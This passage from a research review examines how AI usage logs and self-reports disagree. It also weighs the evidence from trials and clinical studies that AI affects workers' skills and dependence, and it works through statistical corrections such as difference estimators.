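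Anthropic offers several possible reasons. The interviewees may differ from Claude's users, or use other AI products for some tasks. People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or see themselves as more collaborative than they are. They have some reason to present themselves as collaborative, since 69 percent of the general workforce sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work.

But the gap could exist even if everyone answered accurately and the logs were complete, because one figure is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations. Suppose 65 percent of people collaborate with AI in 60 percent of their conversations, and everyone else does so in 23 percent. If they all have the same number of conversations, about 47 percent of conversations would count as augmentation (0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 23). This reproduces the 18-point gap between the two published figures,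 even though each person has correctly named their main way of using AI. Asking interviewees what share of their conversations were collaborative would remove this ambiguity, though that question would be harder to answer.

### The same people in both records

*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) linked survey answers to code at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public body. The survey asked developers whether their productivity had changed since they got Copilot, and 63 people shared their GitHub usernames. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users. They compared each person's commits in the year before and the year after Copilot arrived.

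None of the 25 users said their productivity had fallen, although many made fewer commits than before. The correlation between the change they perceived and the change in their weekly commits was only 0.17. With so few people, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.53, which includes both zero and the 0.38 that Parry and colleagues found. A study would need about 50 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38.

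All three explanations remain possible. Developers who had volunteered for a new tool may have wanted to believe that it worked. The researchers collected commits only from public repositories, so they would have missed code in private ones. Commits also don't capture some benefits developers described in interviews, such as spending less time searching for syntax and getting stuck less often. Stray and colleagues favor a broad view of productivity, under which neither record is wrong. Their logs are more informative about who adopts AI, since Copilot users were committing more than twice as often as non-users before they had the tool.

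For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected much fuller logs by asking 52 people in the US to upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages going back to December 2022. The study concerned personal questions without a single right answer, including questions about careers, so it doesn't cover work with AI in general. A model sorted these questions into eight roles that the AI could play. In four "oracle" roles, the user asks for a judgment, a decision, an interpretation or a finished message. For example, an employee might ask whether a manager's criticism was unfair. In the other four, the user asks for help reaching their own answer, such as by asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair.

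Before seeing any analysis of their histories, participants ranked the roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 identified their most frequent role, not much better than the six or seven expected from random guessing. As a group, participants ranked asking AI to make decisions third, but it was the most common role in the logs.

The errors mostly made people look more independent than their logs did. When participants named a non-oracle role among their top three, it was among the three least common in their logs 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for oracle roles. Random ranking would produce some of that difference, because some non-oracle roles were rare in the logs and anyone who named one would probably be wrong. Starting from the logs is a fairer test, because random ranking would miss both kinds of role equally often. When an oracle role was among the three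 most common in a person's logs, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for non-oracle roles. This difference is better evidence that people tended to understate oracle roles.

Gaps in the logs probably don't explain this. Participants may have used other AI products too, but that use would have to be much less oracle-like than their logged use to account for the pattern. The survey asked about the previous six months, and Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they limited the logs to that period.

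A difference in definitions is harder to rule out. Someone who asks whether a friend's text means the friend is upset may see this as getting help to work it out, while the model labels it as asking for an interpretation. The model agreed with each of two human experts on about 73 percent of messages, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But when participants later saw their results alongside examples of their own messages, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate. About two thirds expressed surprise, which suggests that they hadn't been deliberately hiding anything.

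People may also accept a confident analysis of themselves too readily. A better test would have participants label a sample of their own messages before seeing the model's labels. If they agree with the model on individual messages but still rank the roles wrongly, they have misjudged how often each role occurs. If they disagree on individual messages, they and the model define the roles differently. Cheng and colleagues suggest having people label their own data in future work, and caution that their sample is unusual. Of 932 people who started the first survey, 139 met the requirements, which included regular personal use of ChatGPT or Claude, and 52 completed the study.

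People can also be wrong about what they would do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but 54 percent of participants used it for the first task and more than 21 percent for the second. The gap between stated preferences and behavior was significant for 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. People probably also forget such trivial uses easily, so a survey about the past year may miss many of them, but the experiment didn't test memory directly.

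### Anthropic's linked survey

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and matched the answers of a far larger group, about 9,700 Claude users, to their activity from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, and excluded anyone with fewer than five.

The company sent the survey to a random sample of users, but those who answered don't resemble the US workforce. About 30 percent had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of workers, and only 12 percent were women. Excluding people with few sessions also skews the results toward heavy users.

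In one question, respondents estimated how many of their tasks at work AI could already complete without human help, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Anthropic calls the answer "reported exposure" and compares it with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that it already sees people doing with Claude. Occupations with higher observed exposure also have higher reported exposure, but reported exposure is systematically the larger of the two.

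Respondents may overestimate what AI can do, but Anthropic also points out that not everybody does every task in their occupation, and that its survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks and an analyst does five of them. If AI could do three of her five, she should report 60 percent. If those three are the only tasks in the occupation that people use Claude for, observed exposure is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent, and both figures are correct.

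Another difference is that the survey asked what AI could do, while the logs record what people do with it. An analyst may know that a chatbot could draft her client emails and still prefer to write them herself. Observed exposure also leaves out tasks people do with other companies' AI. For these reasons, the gap is weak evidence that people exaggerate.

Observed exposure describes an occupation, not the individual respondent, so linking doesn't help here. To test for misreporting, Anthropic could ask people which tasks they used Claude for in the past week and compare their answers with their sessions from that week. The answers and the logs would then cover the same people, product, period and activity.

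Linking usage logs to survey answers helps show how attitudes vary with behavior. Respondents who automated a larger share of their sessions said that AI could do more of their work, and they were no less likely than others to report learning more with AI. Handing over whole tasks may teach people what AI can do, or people who already think highly of AI may hand over more. The linked data can't show which comes first. Estimates of any one person's automated share are also imprecise. If half of someone's sessions are truly automated, an estimate from 20 sessions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and one from five sessions has a standard error of 22. These errors largely cancel in an average across thousands of people, but they make relationships between usage and survey answers look weaker than they are.

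### When the log is nearly complete

Logs and self-reports agree much better when the period is short and recent and the log covers almost everything. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. They allowed about half, chosen at random, to use AI and gave them a logged-in ChatGPT account. Two proctors watched each room. About a week later, the researchers asked the students which tools they had used and what for.

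Being allowed to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 66 percentage points according to the logs and 61 points according to the students' own reports. Explaining concepts was the most common use in both records, at 56 percent of students with access in the logs and 46 percent in the self-reports. The students also estimated their time well. Those without AI reported spending an average of 34.3 minutes on the task, about 5 percent more than the 32.6 minutes the survey software recorded. Such a small difference is rare in the studies of phones, although the 35-minute limit made it easy to guess well.

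The logs and self-reports agreed less about writing. In the logs, 29 percent of students with access had AI draft text and 23 percent had it edit text, but only 17 and 14 percent reported doing so. The reported shares for drafting and editing were about three fifths of the logged shares, compared with about four fifths for explaining. Gaps in the log can't explain this, because use that the log missed would make the reported figures higher than the logged ones. Students may have been reluctant to say that AI wrote for them, even though the rules allowed it. They may also not have counted asking for one paragraph as drafting.

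Results from software that detects AI-written text support the logs. A research assistant read the conversations and sorted students by whether AI had done the work for them, worked with them, or both. The software then flagged 86 percent of the text from the first group, 57 percent from those who used it both ways, and 21 percent from those who only worked with AI. The labels therefore reflect where the text came from, which makes underreporting the likelier explanation for at least some of the gap in drafting. The results don't establish whether students forgot, hid their use, or understood the question differently.

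The table shows which explanations each comparison leaves open. Misreporting becomes convincing only when the others are unlikely.

| Comparison | Same people in both records? | Could the log miss relevant work? | Do both measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolving with AI* | No | Yes, anything outside the editor | Only loosely |
| Anthropic's interviews | No | Yes, other AI products and later editing | No, one counts people and the other conversations |
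| Stray and colleagues | Yes | Yes, private code and work other than coding | No, productivity is broader than commits |
| Anthropic's exposure figures | No, the logs describe whole occupations | Yes, other AI products | No, what AI could do and what people use it for |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | To some extent, other AI products | Mostly, if people accept the labels |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Hardly | Mostly |

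Only the last two come close to isolating misreporting, and neither concerns paid work. They also test whether people know what they did with AI, which is easier than knowing what difference it made. The best evidence that people misjudge that difference is still METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Correcting a large log with a small checked sample

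When two records disagree, averaging them makes little sense. The midpoint between 65 percent of people and 47 percent of conversations isn't a share of anything. Researchers can instead use the large log for a first estimate, check a small random sample of cases in depth, and use the sample to correct the estimate. Statisticians call this a difference estimator:

estimate = average label in the whole log + average of (checked value − label) in the checked sample

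Suppose a company labels 49 percent of a million work conversations as automated. It randomly selects 400 of them, and researchers interview each user within a day or two and compare the chatbot's draft with the finished document. They record 1 if the AI did the task with little human input and 0 if it didn't. One analyst took the first draft and spent an hour rewriting it. The label for that conversation is 1 and the checked value is 0, so the correction is −1.

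If 79 of the 400 cases change from automated to not automated and 31 change the other way, the average correction is (31 − 79) ÷ 400, or −12 percentage points. The estimate for the whole log is then 49 − 12 = 37 percent.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 checked cases. The corrections are −1, 0 or 1, and 110 of the 400 (27.5 percent) are not zero, so their variance is 0.275 − 0.12², or about 0.26. The standard error is √(0.26 ÷ 400), or about 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval is 37 percent plus or minus about 5 points. To halve the interval, the company would have to check about 1,600 cases.

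This approach can correct more than the adjustment for sensitivity and specificity if that adjustment relies on people reading transcripts. Readers can see that the model mislabeled a transcript, but not what the analyst did in a word processor. If researchers record a reason for each change, the in-depth check can also show why the records disagree. They might find that mislabeled transcripts account for 4 of the 12 points and work outside the chat accounts for the other 8. Better labels would then remove only the 4 points due to mislabeling.

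In this example, though, the million conversations don't improve precision, because too many labels changed when they were checked. Averaging the 400 checked values alone would also give 37 percent, with a margin of 4.7 points. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, a model's labels for whether a conversation included automation matched the research assistant's 87 percent of the time. If only 13 percent of the company's labels changed and the average correction were still −12 points, the margin would shrink to about 3.3 points, and the company would need about 800 checked cases to match that margin without the log.

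Researchers can also give the log partial weight:

estimate = average checked value + w × (average label in the whole log − average label in the checked sample)

Setting w to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the log. In the example with 110 changed labels, the best value is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 4.2 points.

The correction depends most on the assumption that the checked cases are a random sample of the log, but people can refuse an interview. Suppose the company has to ask 2,000 users to get its 400 cases. The average correction is −12 points among those who agree but would have been −2 among those who refuse, perhaps because people who rewrite everything are more willing to talk about it. The true average correction is then 0.2 × (−12) + 0.8 × (−2) = −4 points, and the true share is 45 percent, which is outside the published interval of 32 to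 42 percent. Researchers have labels for everyone, so they can compare those of people who agree and people who refuse, but similar labels don't guarantee similar corrections.

The checks also have to be accurate. If researchers ask people whether they did the work themselves, the answers may lean toward independence, as the rankings in Cheng and colleagues' study did, and the correction would add that bias to the estimate. Comparing drafts with finished documents is slower but depends less on what people say. Researchers should also define "little human input" in advance and have two people judge some of the same cases without seeing the model's label.

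The 400 cases should come from 400 different people. If the company checked ten conversations from each of 40 people instead, and corrections for the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large and the margin of error would grow from 5 points to more than 8. The correction can also go out of date. A feature that lets people edit documents inside the chat could change how often the labels are wrong, so the company would need a fresh sample before claiming that automation had risen or fallen.

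The same method can correct a survey. If 10,000 workers report using AI for an average of ten hours a week, researchers could ask a random 300 of them to share complete logs from every AI product they use. If the logs show two hours a week less on average than those 300 people reported, the corrected survey average is eight hours. This works only for quantities that complete logs can measure, such as hours of use, so it wouldn't correct estimates of the value of the extra output.

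## Evidence on skill and expertise

Measuring what people can still do without AI requires testing them with the AI switched off, because even a complete log or a well-corrected survey can't measure it. Researchers have run only a few such tests among professionals, and the results conflict.

### What each method can measure

A claim that AI makes workers more or less skilled can refer to unaided skill, expert judgment or skill at using AI. For the consulting analyst, skill at using AI means how good her reports are when she uses a chatbot, compared with the reports of other people using the same one. She could get better at prompting while her understanding of accounts gets worse.

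| Ability | Direct test | What a chat log can show | What she can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | She writes a report without AI | How much work she hands over | Whether she feels rusty |
| Skill at using AI | Several analysts do the same task with the same AI | Whether her conversations seem to succeed | Which techniques she uses |
| Expert judgment | She reviews reports containing known errors | Errors she points out in the chat | Why she trusted or rejected a draft |

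A chat log can't measure unaided skill, because it contains only work done with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one uses AI to practice better and the other to avoid practicing. Asking an analyst about her unaided skill doesn't solve the problem, because she may not have written a report alone for a year.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a practice pattern that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower skill growth. But among newer users who reached an elite contest that bans AI, those who shifted further toward this pattern tended to do better in the contest. The same pattern in a log can therefore accompany weaker or stronger skill. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for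 the contest filters out people who used AI as a substitute for practice.

### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

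The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the trial is good evidence of a loss but weak evidence of its size. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

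The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned how the library works by fixing those errors.

Scores also varied widely within the AI group. The four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, about the same as people without AI. Two others had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have been better programmers to begin with. Telling a random half of the AI group to ask only conceptual questions would test whether doing so raises scores.

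A chess-training experiment comes closer to such a test. *Research platform overview*, a web page about the experiment, explains that all the students got automatic tips and one group could also press a button to see the best move. Both groups improved, but the group with the button learned less than half as much as the other.

It is also hard to stop people from using AI in a test of their unaided skill. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite strict warnings, and participants also used it on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An online test without such checks could easily miss a real loss of skill, because both groups would be using AI.

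In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI finished one task in 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 minutes for those who didn't, but scored lower on quizzes about the content. Immediately afterward, 48 percent of the AI users could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the others. Recalling a line is a poor measure of programming skill, though, since good programmers can look up the exact wording.

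Contractor and Reyes found a benefit instead. Among their Middlebury undergraduates, studying with AI raised scores on a test taken without it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, on top of the gain of about one standard deviation that students made studying without AI. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Some of the initial benefit may come from cheating, because students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. The effect is 0.24 standard deviations when students caught by proctors are excluded, and 0.15 when those who admitted cheating are excluded.

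The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The undergraduates had time set aside to study a topic, while Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible, and the programmers had no need to know Trio afterward. How people use AI probably matters too. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were mostly among students who asked for explanations, while those who had AI generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In both cases, however, participants chose what to ask for.

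These experiments measure how well people learn something new in a single session or over a few weeks, and a quiz an hour after the first lesson may not predict expertise. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because agents require less of the user, but they didn't test an agent.

### Colonoscopy without AI

Colonoscopy records can help test whether experienced doctors lose skill after they start using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Clinics routinely record the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Researchers can use the rate in procedures done without AI to assess doctors' unaided skill.

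*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. After that, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures done without AI in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

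The doctors weren't randomly assigned to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been rushed or tired, and the new patients may have differed in ways the study didn't adjust for. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

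Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the center where it was initially highest, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at the center where it was lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The procedures done with AI in the same three months are a further reason for caution, because their detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, although that difference wasn't significant after adjustment. In randomized trials, AI raises the rate by about 8 points on average. If AI helped at all in Poland, something was lowering detection both with and without it. Doctors might have become less vigilant in general, but a heavier workload or different patients would produce the same result.

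Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors reallocate their skills, practicing less at what the AI does well and paying more attention to other tasks. The study didn't measure whether those other tasks improved, so it can't confirm this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

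A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A later Norwegian trial looked for deskilling and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

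| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But for the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the two phases, which could have hidden a loss.

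Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but patients could still get worse examinations on days when the AI is off.

Training with AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who trained without it. But the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months, then tested everyone without it, would be much stronger evidence than any of these studies.

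### What people think they have learned

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that 68 percent of the Claude users in its linked survey said they learn more with AI, and 57 percent said AI had made their skills more valuable. Users who delegated more were about as likely as others to say they learn more, and more likely to say their skills had gained value. This is some evidence that heavy delegators don't feel they have stopped learning.

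Anthropic cautions that the answers don't rule out skill loss. An analyst can truthfully say she is learning more if a chatbot teaches her about the shipping industry, even while she gets slower at reading accounts herself. Her market value can also rise as her unaided skill falls, because employers pay for what she produces with AI. The similar rate of reported learning doesn't show that delegation has no effect, because heavy delegators may be people who would have learned even more if they had delegated less.

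People may not notice a change in their own skill. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Shen and Tamkin's AI group did report learning less than the other group, consistent with their lower quiz scores. But they answered after the quiz, which may have shown them what they hadn't learned.

People who judged their ability by their work with AI would overestimate it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Performance with AI systematically overestimated later performance without it. In the last phase, people who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. These results don't show what people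 believed about their own ability. Asking people to predict their scores just before an unaided test would show whether they overestimate their ability.

### Do people get better at using AI?

Logs are more useful for studying skill at using AI. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 after it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

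Longer-term users may succeed more often because they have learned to write better prompts, but also because less successful users have left. Suppose 100 people sign up and all use Claude equally often. Half succeed in 75 percent of their conversations and half in 55 percent, for an average of 65 percent. Nobody improves, but within six months 15 people from the first half and 35 from the second stop using Claude. The remaining 50 succeed in 69 percent of their conversations, 4 points more than a new group just like the original one.

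Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that early adopters may have been different from the start. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of users leaving, it could compare the first-month success rates of people who stayed and people who left. It could also follow the same users over time, but it would have to account for improvements in Claude during that period. Experienced users may also state more clearly what they want, which could lead Claude to rate a conversation as successful whether or not the result was good.

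Logs can also provide indirect evidence about expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Sessions counted as successful only if there was evidence such as passing tests or committed code, which is a stricter standard than a chat ending pleasantly. An accountant who can't write a tax program can still recognize when its answers are wrong, but passing tests don't show whether she would catch an error that the tests missed.

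### Anthropic's own engineers

Interviews can show how people experience such changes. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Many described working in areas they would once have avoided, such as back-end engineers building user interfaces.

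Much of this breadth is skill at using AI. One engineer who had built a complex interface told impressed designers, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." He said he couldn't have built it himself. Others may have learned more from working in unfamiliar areas, but the study didn't test what anyone could do without Claude.

Some engineers feared their understanding would become shallower. Debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it but teaches them how the whole system works. With Claude, they can skip most of that reading. Some also worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's code takes the same skills that may fade from relying on it. A security engineer described a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude that someone with less experience might have accepted. Several people said junior colleagues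 now asked them fewer questions, so future experts may also be getting less mentoring.

Not everyone was concerned. One engineer admitted that his skills were fading but expected to recover them if he needed to, while others thought that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

The transcripts confirm that employees delegated more. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Estimated task difficulty also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These figures are consistent with engineers getting less practice at writing code, more practice at planning and review, or both.

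The interviews are limited evidence of how common these experiences are, because Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and those with strong opinions may have replied fastest. Answers weren't anonymous either, and the first item on the *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. Employees of an AI company may hesitate to tell it that its product is making them worse at their jobs, so the fears they did express are more convincing than their enthusiasm. Anthropic could test whether those fears are justified by asking engineers to debug unfamiliar code without Claude once a year, and separately to look for errors planted in code that Claude wrote.

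## Evidence on dependence

People can keep their skills and still be unable or unwilling to work without AI, so a test of unaided skill measures only part of dependence. To study the rest, researchers have used questionnaires, conversation logs, and observations of what happens when AI becomes unavailable.

### When dependence is harmful

If the consulting analyst sends her chatbot forty messages a day, she uses it frequently. If she copies a revenue figure from one of its answers without checking it, she relies on that answer. If her work suffers when the chatbot is down, she depends on it. She could check every figure and still depend on the chatbot. She could also use it once a month, believe whatever it tells her, and hardly notice when it is down.

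*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, recommends keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate. Reliance is appropriate when people adjust their trust to evidence of how well the system performs and act in ways that suit the risk of the task. For example, copying an unchecked figure might be fine in a brainstorming session but careless in a client's report.

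An accountant who can't work without a spreadsheet is dependent too, but it isn't obvious that this harms her. Suppose the spreadsheet saves her two hours on each of 240 working days a year. On two other eight-hour days it fails and she gets nothing done, while an accountant who had always worked on paper would carry on as usual. She loses 16 hours a year because she depends on the spreadsheet, and it saves her 480.

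Showing that dependence on a tool is harmful requires evidence that losing the tool is likely or damaging enough to outweigh the benefit of using it. That could happen if a spreadsheet failed just before a tax deadline, or if the vendor tripled its price once the user had no alternative. Dependence is also more dangerous if the user can no longer tell when the tool is wrong. An invented figure in a chatbot's draft is harder to notice than a spreadsheet that won't open, and an analyst who has forgotten how to read accounts may send that figure to a client.

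Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*. They consider someone who gains GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars to have lost a skill, but not to be disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, make judgments that reflect their own values, or act on those values. By that standard, the decline in the accountant's arithmetic probably doesn't matter, but an analyst's loss of the ability to spot misleading accounts does.

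### Questionnaire scales

A nine-item scale in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) treats heavy AI use much like a gaming problem. Respondents say whether, in the past year, they have often felt insecure when they couldn't access generative AI, tried to use it less and failed, or regularly hidden their use from others. The answers fit the expected statistical pattern reasonably well, which is evidence that the items belong together. But an employee may answer yes for reasons other than dependence. She may hide her AI use because her manager disapproves of it, or fail to cut down because her employer requires it.

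A scale should also do more than measure frequent use. Oh and colleagues used part of another scale, LLM-D12, to choose ten participants for a diary study in which they went four days without language models. Scores for dependence on AI as a practical tool could range from 6 to 36. The four participants who used language models most, at least 21 times a day, averaged 21.5, while the two who used them least, 6 to 10 times a day, scored 25 and 26. A heavy user can therefore score lower than a lighter one, but this sample can't show how use and dependence are related in general, because the researchers selected people for both.

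The best test of a self-report dependence scale would be to take AI away and see whether the work of high scorers suffers more. Some published checks are much weaker. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a three-item trust scale that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, which isn't the same as relying on it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) compared scores on a reliance scale with how 14 students described their behavior in interviews. Students who misjudge their habits in a questionnaire may misjudge them in the same way in an interview.

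### Signs of dependence in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. They called this "disempowerment potential". Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

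A study of disempowerment in conversations with AI treated "reliance and dependency" as a separate factor that might make disempowerment more likely. Claude labeled dependence moderate if a person had difficulty functioning without AI, and severe if they couldn't function at all. It gave one of these labels to 3,850 conversations, about one in 390. In one group of severe cases, people asked for guidance on decisions as basic as whether to shower or eat first. Disempowerment potential was more common where the signs of dependence were stronger, although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

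These rates are weak evidence about dependence at work. An initial screen removed purely technical conversations, and a programmer who can't code without Claude has little reason to say so while Claude is working.

Transcripts also seldom show what people do after a chat, though some contain clues. In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted false beliefs. In another 0.018 percent, they found signs that people had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The second figure excludes people who never told Claude about their regret, so the true rate is probably higher. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone became more dependent over months.

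Labeling errors could make the rates too high instead. If Claude labeled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the 0.076 percent reported for false beliefs. In tests, more than 95 percent of Claude's labels were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but that figure counts labeling a moderate case as severe as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

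User ratings wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average.

### Combining logs, a survey and a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examines emotional use of ChatGPT, such as treating it as a friend. It combines an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey with 4,076 responses, and a 28-day trial that 981 people completed. For about 400 users, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more signs of emotional use in their logs. The same design could be used to study dependence at work, though the findings don't carry over.

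In logs of ordinary use, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. People who want emotional conversations may be more likely to choose voice, which would produce the difference in the logs even if voice had no effect.

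The trial couldn't show whether heavy use causes dependence. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but they chose how much longer to spend. The heaviest users reported more emotional dependence, which could be a result of their use or a reason for it. The trial had no group without AI, and only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished. The researchers measured dependence with a questionnaire and never took ChatGPT away. A similar study of workers could end with a period without AI.

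### Outages, bans and randomized removal

Taking AI away is the most direct test of dependence, because dependence is defined by what happens without AI. Outages and bans remove access even for people who would never volunteer to lose it, such as the developers who refused to do tasks without AI in METR's second trial. But even a large fall in output may be temporary.

Suppose a report took the analyst five hours before she had a chatbot and takes two with it. When the chatbot goes down, her first report takes seven hours, five more than with the chatbot. After two weeks without it, a report takes her five and a half. Three of the five extra hours come from losing the chatbot's help. Another hour and a half comes from temporary adjustment, such as finding her old templates. Only the remaining half hour might reflect a lasting loss of skill.

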